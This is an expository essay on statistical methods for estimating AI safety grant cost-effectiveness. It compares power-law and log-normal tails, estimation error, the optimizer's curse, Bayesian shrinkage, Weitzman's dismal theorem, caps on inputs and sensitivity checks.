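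Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting power law even for data that don't follow one. To test the fit, the analyst generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and records the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between each dataset and its fit. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with a power law. In their tests, samples of up to 100 values typically passed whether they were drawn from a power law, a log-normal or an exponential distribution.

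To compare the power law with a log-normal, the analyst fits both to the same tail. For each observation in the tail, the analyst subtracts the logarithm of the log-normal's density from the logarithm of the power law's density, then adds up the differences. A positive total favours the power law, and a negative total favours the log-normal. A second p-value indicates how often chance alone would produce a total at least this far from zero if the two fitted equally well.

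Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets suspected of following power laws and ruled out the power law for seven. Only the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick* gave it really convincing support, and even there the direct comparison with a log-normal was inconclusive. The table shows seven of the other datasets.

| Quantity | Observations | Observations in the tail | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|
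| Citations to scientific papers | 415,229 | 3,455 | 2.16 ± 0.06 |
| Papers per mathematician | 401,445 | 988 | 3.3 ± 0.1 |
| Populations of US towns and cities | 19,447 | 580 | 1.37 ± 0.08 |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 9,101 | 547 | 1.4 ± 0.2 |
| Sales of bestselling books | 633 | 139 | 2.7 ± 0.3 |
| Customers affected by power cuts | 211 | 59 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Deaths in wars, relative to population | 115 | 70 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |

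The tests could not rule out a log-normal or a power law for any of these seven datasets. Even for citations, with 3,455 papers in the tail, the two fit about equally well. That tail holds less than 1% of the papers, so if the tail of cost-effectiveness started equally far out, a set of 100 grants would probably contain at most one grant from it.

Clauset and colleagues point out that the choice between a log-normal and a power law matters even when both fit the data about equally well, because the two can give enormously different predictions for rare, large events.

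### Estimates for global health programmes

Health economists have produced the best-known collections of cost-effectiveness estimates, which measure benefits in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. *Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness* (Horton, Gelband and colleagues, 2017) drew on 149 studies, fewer than two per intervention on average. The work was part of the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities* (DCP3).

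In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, Dickens (2025) fitted a power law to the DCP3 estimates for 93 interventions and found an α of 1.11. He then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check how well several distributions fit.

| Shape | p-value |
|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.96 |
| Power law | 0.79 |
| Gamma | 0.08 |
| Normal | below 0.000001 |

These results clearly rule out a normal distribution and count somewhat against a gamma. They don't favour a power law over a log-normal, as Dickens acknowledges near the top of his post despite its title. A commenter objects that Dickens claims too much in the title and opening, because the two distributions can have quite different implications for how much effort to put into finding the very best programmes.

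Dickens's test is also more lenient than the procedure above. He estimated the parameters from the same data he tested, but used a version of the test that assumes they are known in advance. He notes that this can make a fit look better than it is. He also fitted all 93 estimates instead of finding where a tail begins, and he did not compare the two shapes by likelihood ratio, though with so few estimates that comparison would probably have been inconclusive.

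The fitted exponent, α = 1.11, is very uncertain. If all 93 estimates followed a pure power law, its standard error would be 1.11/√93, or about 0.12. In Dickens's simulations of 93 estimates, which included some estimation error, the fitted exponents had a standard deviation of 0.27. The variation is probably larger because he used a form of the power law that starts at zero and has a second parameter to fit. With a standard deviation of 0.27, an α of 1.11 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the data don't show whether the mean is finite. Even if the estimates followed a pure power law, distinguishing 1.11 from 1 would take about 400 of them.

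### How estimation error fattens the tail

A programme can rank near the top because it is excellent or because somebody overestimated it. To see how much this matters, Dickens generated 10,000 "true" values from a power law, multiplied each by a random log-normal error with a σ of 0.5, and fitted a power law to the results. He then tried larger errors, with a σ of 1.

| True α | Fitted α, error σ = 0.5 | Fitted α, error σ = 1 |
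|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 1.2 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| 1.4 | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| 1.8 | 1.54 | 1.11 |

With the larger errors, a true α of 1.8 looks like 1.11, the figure for DCP3. This greatly changes the expected value, because the mean of a power law is about 10 times its minimum when α is 1.11 and 2.25 times when α is 1.8. With the smaller errors, Dickens estimates that the true α for DCP3 is about 1.15, which gives a mean 7.7 times the minimum. He also found that very small errors (σ = 0.2) slightly raised the fitted exponent in samples of 93.

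This is consistent with Breiman's theorem, under which an independent log-normal factor leaves a power law's exponent unchanged, because the theorem describes only the far tail. Dickens fitted the whole range, and the errors change the middle of the distribution, where most of the values are.

Errors with a σ of 1 also make the data fit a power law noticeably worse, but only in a large sample. The fit was clearly poor with 10,000 values, while most samples of 93 still had p-values above 0.5. So the good fit to DCP3 is only weak evidence of how large its errors are.

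The DCP3 source table suggests that errors in cost-effectiveness estimates could be large. Horton (2018), in *Details of Interventions Included in Figures 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, and 7.4*, gives a cost of $4 to $591 per DALY for preventing malaria in pregnancy, a factor of about 150. Some of that range may reflect real differences between places. Four other interventions, including female condoms for sex workers in South Africa, are "cost-saving", meaning they save more money than they cost. They have no meaningful number of DALYs per dollar, so an analyst has to leave them out or make up a value, even though they may be among the best interventions in the table.

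Adding estimates from more causes, as Dickens would like, could put more errors in the tail. In the comments on his post, Vasco Grilo estimates that a project to improve the welfare of farmed shrimp averts the equivalent of 639 DALYs per dollar. If he uses another organisation's view of how bad different intensities of pain are instead of his own, the estimate falls by a factor of about 1,300, to 0.484. Whether this project is an extreme outlier therefore depends on a single judgement about pain.

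### Vivalt's near-normal effects

The economist Eva Vivalt found that the effects of aid programmes are close to normally distributed, which seems to contradict all of this. Robin Hanson, another economist, contrasted her finding with talk of power laws in charity, and Kaufman's *Effectiveness* (2015) responds to him.

Kaufman explains that Vivalt measured the size of programmes' effects, not their cost-effectiveness. Her data came from randomised trials collected by the research organisation AidGrade, and she expressed each effect in standard deviations of the outcome, so better stoves would score 0.51 if they reduced chest pain by 0.51 standard deviations. This measure leaves out cost and gives a change of one standard deviation the same score whether the outcome is school attendance or malaria. If one programme has an effect of 0.4 at $1 per person and another has an effect of 0.2 on the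 same outcome at $500 per person, the first is 1,000 times as cost-effective even though its effect is only twice as large.

The effects in Vivalt's data may also look more alike than they are. Kaufman notes that researchers avoid studying programmes with very small effects, because detecting them would take large, expensive trials. Some programmes also have no standard size. A cash payment for school attendance could be $10 or $100, and averaging the trials hides the difference.

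Kaufman used cost-effectiveness estimates from DCP2, the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities*. Their mean was 21.5 and their standard deviation 47.7, apparently in DALYs per $1,000. A normal distribution with those values would imply that about a third of the programmes were harmful. A log-normal fitted much better, with a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.93 in base-10 logarithms. In natural logarithms, σ is about 2.1, almost the same as for an interval of 1 to 1,000.

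That log-normal has a mean of about 36, but the estimates average 21.5. A small sample usually misses the largest values, which would explain some of the gap. The true tail could also be thinner than a log-normal's, and a comparison of only a log-normal and a power law would not show this.

### Fitting only the tail

Instead of choosing between two families, an analyst can fit one that covers several kinds of tail. Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, recommends the generalised Pareto distribution. For values above a high threshold u, it says that

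chance of exceeding u + y = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), an exponential. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a largest possible value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the tails of most ordinary distributions approach one of these forms as the threshold rises. The middle of the data no longer affects the answer.

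This greatly changed his estimate for the Carrington-sized storm discussed earlier. Fitted to a record of 373 storms, a power law gave a 17.6% chance per decade. The generalised Pareto distribution gave 0.33%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 4%, and fitted the largest storms better.

Roodman later revised these figures because standard methods assume large samples, and very large storms are rare. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (2017), he tested several methods on millions of artificial datasets. For most methods, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 90% of the time. The best method widened his interval for a Carrington-sized storm to between 0% and 11.6% per decade, and a separate correction raised his central estimate to 0.70%. The new upper bound is close to the 12% in the study he had criticised.

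The same problem would be worse for cost-effectiveness. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n. If an analyst fitted the 20 best programmes in DCP3 and found a ξ of 0.9 (an α of 1.11), the 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 1.75. That range includes both a nearly exponential tail and one with an infinite mean.

Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution can also make a log-normal look like a power law. In theory, a log-normal's tail approaches the exponential form, but extremely slowly. For the log-normal with an interval of 1 to 1,000, the matching power-law tail has an α of 1.2 just above the 95th percentile, 1.5 just above the 99th and 1.8 just above the 99.9th. An exponent that keeps rising with the threshold suggests a log-normal, but moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile leaves only one-fiftieth of the tail data.

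### What AI safety funders can use instead

Evidence from health doesn't transfer easily to AI safety. *How much do solutions differ in effectiveness* (2023), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gathers datasets from several fields to check whether the differences seen in global health also appear elsewhere. Benjamin Todd, who wrote *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, accepts in a discussion of it that such data leave out research and advocacy, whose results are hard to measure, so he expects the true differences to be larger. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the distribution is log-normal or a power law, and AI safety funding goes largely to the kinds of work that these data omit.

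Citations are the proxy with the most data. Their fitted α of 2.16 implies a finite mean, but a funder wants to know how much risk a paper removes. If risk removed is proportional to citations raised to a power k, its tail exponent is 2.16/k. For example, if doubling citations quadrupled the risk removed, k would be 2 and the exponent would be 1.08. If k were above 2.16, the mean would be infinite. Nobody knows k, or whether risk removed rises with citations at all, so even a perfectly measured citation tail would leave the question open.

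Data on career outcomes have similar problems. Lotka's rule, which implies a tail exponent near 1, describes how many papers most scientists write. Among mathematicians with at least 133 papers, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 3.3. If Lotka's rule held beyond that point, one in 10 of these mathematicians would have written at least 1,330 papers, but the fitted tail gives about one in 2,000. A training programme with 50 graduates is far too small to reveal such a change in the tail.

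Rating past grants from 1 to 10 can't reveal a heavy tail, because the best grant can score at most 10 times as much as the worst. Asking raters how many average grants each grant was worth would remove this limit. The answers would still be opinions, though, and Dickens's simulations show that errors in opinions can look like differences between grants.

All three proxies describe work that somebody chose to fund. A commenter on SoGive's proposal points out that funders tend to support the best health programmes until those programmes can't use any more money. The programmes still looking for donors then have a thinner tail than the full set. In AI safety, a funder's past grants could similarly overstate what the next grant will achieve.

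### Differences between projects and uncertainty about one project

A cost-effectiveness model of a single grant requires a distribution for what that grant might achieve, given what the funder knows about it. Even good data on past grants would instead show how much projects differ from each other.

How much effects vary across projects can be completely different from how uncertain a funder is about any one project. Suppose 1,000 grants all reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same amount, but nobody knows whether that amount is tiny or large. The uncertainty about each grant is huge even though their effects are identical. Now suppose the effects of 1,000 health programmes differ by a factor of 1,000, and a large trial has measured each one precisely. A funder who has read the trial of one programme has little uncertainty about it, and the heavy tail across the other 999 doesn't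 affect its expected value.

Published estimates mix the two. If the true values and the errors are independent and both log-normal, then

σ² of the estimates = σ² of the true values + σ² of the errors

The DCP2 estimates have a σ of about 2.1. If the errors have a σ of 1, the true values have a σ of about 1.9, and their mean is 6 times their median, compared with 10 times for the raw estimates. If the errors have a σ of 1.5, the ratio falls to about 3. A modeller who copies the spread of published estimates therefore treats estimation errors as real differences in cost-effectiveness.

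In AI safety, much of the uncertainty is also common to every grant. The probability of catastrophe in the worked grant has an interval of 1% to 30%, and the same interval applies to any other AI safety project a funder might choose instead. Comparing the outcomes of AI safety grants can't narrow this interval, and the shared uncertainty doesn't average out across a large portfolio, as differences between projects can.

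Data on differences are most useful when a funder knows almost nothing about a new project except its type. The funder can then use them as a starting point, or prior, for judging an estimate of that project. But the funder would still have to allow for both shapes, and an unlikely shape can dominate the result. The worked grant saves 21,400 expected lives under the log-normal and 548,000 under the power law capped at 100%. If the funder is 90% confident in the log-normal and gives the power law the other 10%, the expected number is about 74,000 lives, at $135 each instead of $466 under the log-normal alone, and almost three-quarters of those lives come from the power law.

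## Should a very high estimate be accepted, reduced or capped?

A funder should accept the mean of a distribution that reflects what they believe about a grant. The distribution in a cost-effectiveness model seldom does, because it usually leaves out what the funder knew before the estimate was made. Including that knowledge nearly always lowers a very high estimate, but the reduction can be anywhere from tenfold to more than a thousandfold, depending on how the funder thinks similar projects vary. A cap helps when it represents a real limit, but otherwise the result mostly depends on which cap the modeller chose.

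### The case for accepting the estimate

Suppose a funder can make 1,000 independent grants of $1 million, each with a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives. Any one grant will probably fail, but about ten will succeed, saving about a million lives in total at about $1,000 per life. A funder who rejected every grant because it was unlikely to succeed would miss the chance to save those lives.

People routinely act on small probabilities. Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5%, and that most of the dangers people insure against, such as a car crash, are that unlikely. He attributes around half or more of the expected harm from climate change to such outcomes.

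This argument assumes the funder believes the distribution. The worked grant's lowest figure, $18 per life, depends on a chance of enormous success that no expert stated. A funder who thinks the true chance is far smaller can correct the distribution and doesn't need a special rule against rare outcomes.

### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

Even if estimates are unbiased, the option a funder picks for having the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because the highest estimate is often an overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

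Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a funder who believes it will be disappointed by that much on average. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* first reported. Their *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) puts the average at 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the funder picks the best option 73% of the time.

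The optimizer's curse gets worse with more options and noisier estimates. Among 30 equally good options with normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average about two standard deviations too high. If the errors are log-normal with a σ of 2, as they might easily be in AI safety, the top-rated of 30 equally good grants will typically seem about 60 times as good as it is.

Avoiding formal models doesn't prevent the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares how they feel about several groups is also choosing the one that looks best, based on uncertain and possibly biased judgements.

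According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the options' true values as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the middle of it. Statisticians apply this adjustment, called shrinkage, to many kinds of noisy data.

### GiveWell's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues for shrinkage in charity evaluation in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one is the safer choice, although its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a review website, adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Three five-star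 reviews then give a beer a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give it 4.70.

When evaluating charities, Karnofsky starts with the funder's prior for a project's value. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normal, the final estimate is an average of the prior mean and the initial estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the initial estimate is 10. The final estimate is 5 if the error has a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.1 if the error has a standard deviation of 10.

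He then considers estimates so rough that the error is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of X with an error of X gives

final estimate = X ÷ (X² + 1)

The adjusted estimate under Karnofsky's formula peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls, so an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Karnofsky uses this result to counter "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people, X, if refused. Someone who gives the threat a 99.99% chance of being empty still calculates an expected harm of 0.0001X, which justifies paying if X is large enough, whereas under Karnofsky's formula the expected harm shrinks as the threat grows.

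GiveWell's follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, shows that more evidence raises the peak of the final estimate. If four independent and equally rough estimates all give X, the final estimate can reach 1, instead of 0.5 with only one. The post therefore favors checking a charity from many angles over refining a single calculation. AI safety funders will find this hard, because separate models of a grant often use the same guesses about the risk and about how much research reduces it.

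In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that funders should adjust estimates, but saw no conflict with maximising expected value, provided they calculate it correctly. He also doubted that the error grows as fast as the estimate, X. If it grew only as the square root of X, the final estimate would be X ÷ (X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky replied that he was holding constant the chance that a charity is no better than average, which seemed reasonable to him for rough calculations. Karnofsky's result that very high estimates count for less therefore depends on how the error grows, and nobody has measured that for AI safety.

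### How the prior's shape determines the reduction

Errors in cost-effectiveness models usually multiply the true value rather than add to it. Let V be a grant's true value and E its estimate, both as multiples of a typical grant's value, and suppose ln E equals ln V plus a normal error with standard deviation s. By Bayes's rule, the posterior density of ln V is proportional to its prior density times the density of the error at ln E − ln V.

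If the prior is log-normal with a median of 1 and a σ of τ, the product is proportional to

exp[−(ln V)²/(2τ²) − (ln E − ln V)²/(2s²)]

Completing the square gives another normal curve for ln V, with mean k × ln E and variance ks², where k = τ²/(τ² + s²). The mean of V is then

final estimate = E^k × e^(ks²/2)

With τ = 1 and s = 2, k is 0.2, so the prior shrinks the logarithm of every estimate by four-fifths. An estimate of 10,000 becomes 6.3 × 1.49, or about 9.

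For a power-law prior, the density of ln V is proportional to e^(−α ln V), and the product is proportional to

exp[−α ln V − (ln E − ln V)²/(2s²)]

This is also a normal curve, with mean ln E − αs² and variance s², so

final estimate = E × e^(−(α − ½)s²)

A power law thus divides every estimate by the same factor. When α = 1.1 and s = 2, that factor is about 11, so an estimate of 10,000 becomes about 900. The formula leaves out the power law's lower limit, so it works only for estimates well above that limit.

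The table shows final estimates for three priors with a median of 1, again with s = 2. The power-law estimates include the effect of the distribution's lower limit. The wider log-normal (σ = 1.9) has roughly the same spread as the DCP2 health programmes after adjusting for estimation errors.

| Estimate | Log-normal prior, σ = 1 | Log-normal prior, σ = 1.9 | Power-law prior, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
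| 100 | 3.7 | 23 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 204 | 910 |
| 1 million | 24 | 1,810 | 90,700 |
| 10 billion | 149 | 143,000 | 907 million |

If the prior is log-normal, each doubling of value reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a higher estimate is more likely to be mostly error. With a power-law prior, the factor is the same for every doubling, so an estimate of 10 billion is no more suspect than one of 10,000.

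For an estimate of 10,000, the width of the prior matters more than its shape. Widening the log-normal multiplies the final estimate by about 22, while switching from the wider log-normal to the power law multiplies it by 4.5. For much larger estimates, the shape matters more.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of grants when some estimates are more reliable than others, but not when every grant has the same prior and the same error. Suppose a health charity has an estimate of 20 with an error σ of only 0.5. Under the narrower log-normal, its estimate shrinks to 12, which is still above the AI safety grant's 9.4. Under the power law, the grant ranks far higher, at 910 compared with 17 for the charity.

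A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* objects that strong shrinkage requires the errors to be about as large as the true differences between projects. If the best project is ten standard deviations above the average, a normally distributed error hardly affects its estimate. The objection holds for errors of a fixed size, but not for errors that multiply the true value, because those are largest for the best projects. With such errors, even the power law divides estimates by about 220 when s is 3.

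### Choosing a prior

Karnofsky declined to write down a prior for charity. He asked whether someone judging a deworming charity should start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and noted that nobody had any of these averages.

The choice can determine whether the worked grant is worth funding. In its log-normal version, the grant has a median cost of $7,200 per life and a combined σ of about 2.3. The funder can treat the median as an estimate and σ as its error. If the prior is log-normal with a σ of 1 and the typical grant saves a life for $5,000, shrinkage raises the worked grant's cost from $466 to about $3,500 per expected life. If the typical grant instead saves a life for $50,000, the worked grant's cost rises to about $24,000 and it no longer beats a $5,000 benchmark.

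Dickens, whose fit to health data appears in the previous section, tried both kinds of prior in earlier work on choosing between causes. He measured cost-effectiveness in multiples of that of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. His initial estimates were 11 for malaria nets, 20,000 for a campaign to improve the treatment of farm animals, and 10^40 for AI safety. For the AI safety estimate, he assumed an error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

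A power law with α = 1.1 reduced the AI safety estimate to about 3 × 10^34. A log-normal prior with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude reduced it to 225, compared with 16 for the animal campaign and 6 for malaria nets. The log-normal results are medians and the power-law results are means, but this explains almost none of the gap between the two AI safety estimates, because the log-normal mean would be about 420.

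Dickens preferred the log-normal because he didn't find the power law's results plausible. Even with α = 3, the power law implied that a dollar for AI safety did as much good as $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly. He admitted that this was weak reasoning. It also limits what he can learn from the model, because a prior chosen to avoid extreme conclusions will avoid them even if they are true.

The researcher Carl Shulman argues that thin-tailed priors have absurd consequences of their own. In a comment on GiveWell's follow-up, he notes that astronomers spent a few million dollars a year for a couple of decades and tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction. If humanity has a long future, work like this is enormously cost-effective. But under a normal prior, and to a lesser extent a log-normal one, such cost-effectiveness is almost impossible. Under the narrower log-normal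 above, a project has about a one in 400 billion chance of being 1,000 times as good as the median. Someone with such a prior would have to conclude, without looking at any evidence about the future, that humanity almost certainly faces an early end or a cramped existence. Shulman calls this the "Charity Doomsday Argument".

Karnofsky replied that he still found a log-normal prior defensible and was sceptical of very large claims about what a donation could do. Shulman's argument is convincing against being nearly certain that the tail is thin, but it doesn't establish that a power law is correct.

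A funder can give some weight to both shapes and revise the weights after seeing the estimate. Suppose the funder starts with 90% on the narrower log-normal and 10% on the power law. An estimate of 10,000 is about 6.6 times as likely under the power law, so the power law's weight rises to 42% and the final estimate is about 390. If the estimate is one million, that single rough number raises the power law's weight above 99%, and the final estimate is about 90,000.

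This happens because the calculation assumes that nobody makes gross mistakes. Suppose instead that one estimate in 100 contains a gross mistake, such as a wrong unit, which makes the estimate unrelated to the truth and equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between 10^-8 and 10^8. The table shows the effect under the power-law prior.

| Estimate | Final estimate without blunders | Final estimate with 1% blunders |
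|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 910 | 430 |
| 1 million | 90,700 | 520 |
| 10 million | 907,000 | 410 |

Beyond about 10,000, a higher estimate barely raises the final estimate, even though the prior has a heavy tail, because it is more likely to be a blunder. The assumed 1% rate of blunders may be too low, since NunoSempere's conversion of Rethink Priorities' default settings and Jones's cost calculation both appear to contain unit errors.

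### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists had a similar debate about climate change. Martin Weitzman asked in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in about two centuries. His "dismal theorem" implies that the answer is infinite if there is no limit on how bad things could get.

C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, after any damage from climate change. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is about 2. Someone living on a hundredth of today's consumption would therefore value an extra unit about 10,000 times as much as someone does today. The amount people should give up today for an extra unit in the future is proportional to the mean of e^(−ηY), where Y = ln C.

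If Y is normal with mean μ and a known standard deviation σ, the mean of e^(−ηY) is e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite. But people have to infer σ from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman gives σ a prior proportional to σ^(−k), where k represents the strength of earlier knowledge, and averages over all possible values of σ. Y then has a Student-t distribution with n + k degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails.

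As Y falls, its probability now shrinks according to a power law, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. With ten degrees of freedom, moving from Y = −50 to Y = −100 makes an outcome about 2,000 times less likely but an extra unit about 10^43 times more valuable. The mean is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman shows the same result for many other distributions in place of the bell curve.

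Models of AI safety grants can have the same problem with good outcomes instead of bad ones. Suppose a modeller has five expert estimates of a grant's effect, fits a normal curve to their logarithms and accounts for uncertainty about the curve's standard deviation. The logarithm of the effect then follows a Student-t distribution. Unless the effect has an upper limit, its mean is infinite, even though the modeller never chose a power law.

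Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he links to what society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. The minimum is 1% of today's consumption if he values survival at 100 times annual consumption per person, a common value for one human life, and 0.1% if he values the survival of civilisation at ten times as much.

A simplified example shows how much the floor matters. Suppose consumption has a 95% chance of staying at today's level and a 5% chance of falling by at least 63%. In the second case, the fall in ln C is at least 1 and follows a power law with an exponent of 3. With η = 2 and no time discounting, an extra unit of future consumption is worth about 10 units today if the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and about 200 if it is 0.1%.

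Weitzman acknowledges that any such limit can leave "uncomfortably big numbers" that depend on parameters nobody really understands. He thinks the only legitimate way to avoid this is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

### Replies to Weitzman

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), agreeing with Weitzman that the choice of distribution is important but arguing that his theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition involves how people value extreme losses. According to Bailey's column on the dispute, *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Nordhaus objects that Weitzman assumes societies are so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a catastrophe.

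The mathematics supports this objection. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, however poor people become, its expected value is finite whatever the probability distribution.

If harm has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Numbers from Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) provide an example. He fitted a normal distribution and a power law to the same two facts about warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases: a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. At a concentration of 700 parts per million, the power law gives a 3.2% chance of at least 10°C of warming and the normal gives 0.1%. But the normal gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C, compared with 25% for the power law. If warming below 5°C did no harm and harm reached its maximum at 5°C, the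 normal distribution would justify more spending.

Weitzman agrees that a heavy tail in temperature isn't enough by itself. Under a standard formula for climate damage, 10°C of warming costs only 19% of world output. With 2% annual economic growth, people in two centuries would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. He thinks this formula is far too mild for such temperatures but says nobody knows the right one. He also says he cares more about the basic idea than about the mathematical form he first gave it.

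Nordhaus later concluded, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. His objection about risk aversion matters less for the basic AI safety chain, which counts every life equally and so has no risk aversion. If the model counts only people now alive, the value at stake also has a firm limit, so the expected benefit cannot be infinite. Weitzman's warning about arbitrary limits still applies to models that count future generations.

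### Which caps have a reason behind them

The best-justified caps follow from what an input means. For example, a grant cannot remove more than 100% of a risk. A modeller can often lower this cap by considering what the grant is for. If a grant protects AI companies' models from theft, and theft accounts for at most 10% of the total risk, the grant can remove at most 10% of the total. When the worked example uses a power law, lowering the cap from 100% to 10% raises the cost from $18 to $68 per life.

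Grants also cannot together remove more than 100% of the risk. Suppose funders expect to make 5,000 grants like the one in the worked example, at a total cost of $50 billion, and none of them does harm. The average grant can then remove at most 0.02% of the risk. The power law with a cap of 100% has a mean of 0.073%, so it cannot describe all 5,000 grants. The shared limit applies directly to the mean, whereas a cap on individual draws can still leave the mean much too high.

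Physical limits such as the speed of light do cap the value of the future, but the cap is too high to make an AI safety grant easy to compare with malaria nets.

Other caps, such as the 1,000-year and 2.5% cut-offs in Rethink Priorities' models, have no such basis, because nothing in the world changes at exactly 1,000 years or at the 97.5th percentile.

A modeller who uses an arbitrary cap often has a belief that would be better modelled directly. For example, they might stop counting benefits after 1,000 years because they doubt that a grant made today could still matter by then. They could instead give the grant's influence a 0.1% chance of ending each year. With a constant population and a yearly extinction risk of 0.01%, the benefit then lasts 909 years on average, close to the 952 years under the cut-off. If the yearly chance of the influence ending is 0.05% instead, the average is 1,667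 years. Historians could help estimate this chance by studying how long the effects of past laws and institutions lasted.

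## Which sensitivity checks show the assumptions that matter?

The most important assumption in the worked grant is the top of the expert's range for the share of the risk that the grant removes. If that figure were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the grant would cost about $5,020 per life instead of $466 and would narrowly miss a $5,000 benchmark. The mean probability of catastrophe would have to fall from 9.3% to below 0.9% to push the cost above $5,000.

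Eight checks show which assumptions matter. They cover, in order, the distributions, the simulation, the relations between inputs, and the funder's decision. The figures below use log-normal inputs unless another shape is named. With those inputs, the $10 million grant saves an expected 21,400 lives. The benchmark would save 2,000 for the same money.

### Changing the shape, the width and the cap

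The quickest check is to change the shape of one input's distribution, keep its 90% interval and recalculate the result. For the probability of catastrophe, the shapes in the earlier tables give costs between about $280 and $810 per life, with the power law cut off at 100%. For the share removed, they give costs between $18 and $700. The result depends more on the shape chosen for the share removed, so that is the one for the modeller to spend time on.

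This check assumes that the interval is right. If the expert was overconfident and the range for the share removed is really an 80% interval, the log-normal version gives a cost of $112 per life instead of $466, which is a bigger change than most changes in shape produce. The modeller should also vary the width and prefer shapes that match the expert's median as well as the interval, such as a log-logistic instead of a pure power law.

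The next check is to vary the cap and plot the mean against it on log-log axes. If the line flattens, values beyond that point don't matter. If it keeps rising in a straight line, the input has a power-law tail with an infinite mean, and the slope is 1 − α. In the worked grant, with a log-normal for the share removed, the cost per life is $628 with a cap of 0.1%, $486 with a cap of 1% and $467 with a cap of 10%, so the cap hardly matters above 1%.

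Calculating this line from a formula is safer than simulating it, because a simulated line always goes flat above the largest value drawn, even if the true mean is infinite. A flat line also doesn't show that the tail is realistic, since assuming a thin tail always produces a flat line.

### The share of the mean from the best 1% of draws

The modeller checks how much the answer depends on rare successes by sorting the draws, adding up the top 1% and dividing by the total. In the example grant, the top 1% of draws account for about half of the expected lives saved, and the top 0.1% account for 23%.

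The inputs behind those draws make the result easier to judge. In a typical draw from the top 1%, the probability of catastrophe is about 18% and the grant removes about one part in 2,000 of the risk. The probability is well inside the expert's interval, but the share removed is nearly five times the upper end of the expert's interval for that input. The funder can ask the expert whether a $10 million grant could remove that much of the risk.

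A grant with a well-established 1% chance of success gets all of its value from the top 1% of draws, so a large share from those draws isn't evidence of a mistake. A simulation can also underestimate this share, because the run may not contain the largest values. When the true mean is infinite, the share approaches 100% as the number of draws grows.

### Testing the simulation itself

A simulated mean varies from run to run. For a log-normal result, the standard error of that mean, as a fraction of the true mean, is

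relative error = √[(e^(σ²) − 1) ÷ N]

where N is the number of independent draws and σ is the standard deviation of the result's natural logarithm. The worked grant has a σ of 2.34.

| σ of the result | Relative error with 10,000 draws | Draws needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 170 |
| 2.34 (worked grant) | 15% | 24,000 |
| 3 | 90% | 810,000 |
| 4 | 2,980% | 890 million |

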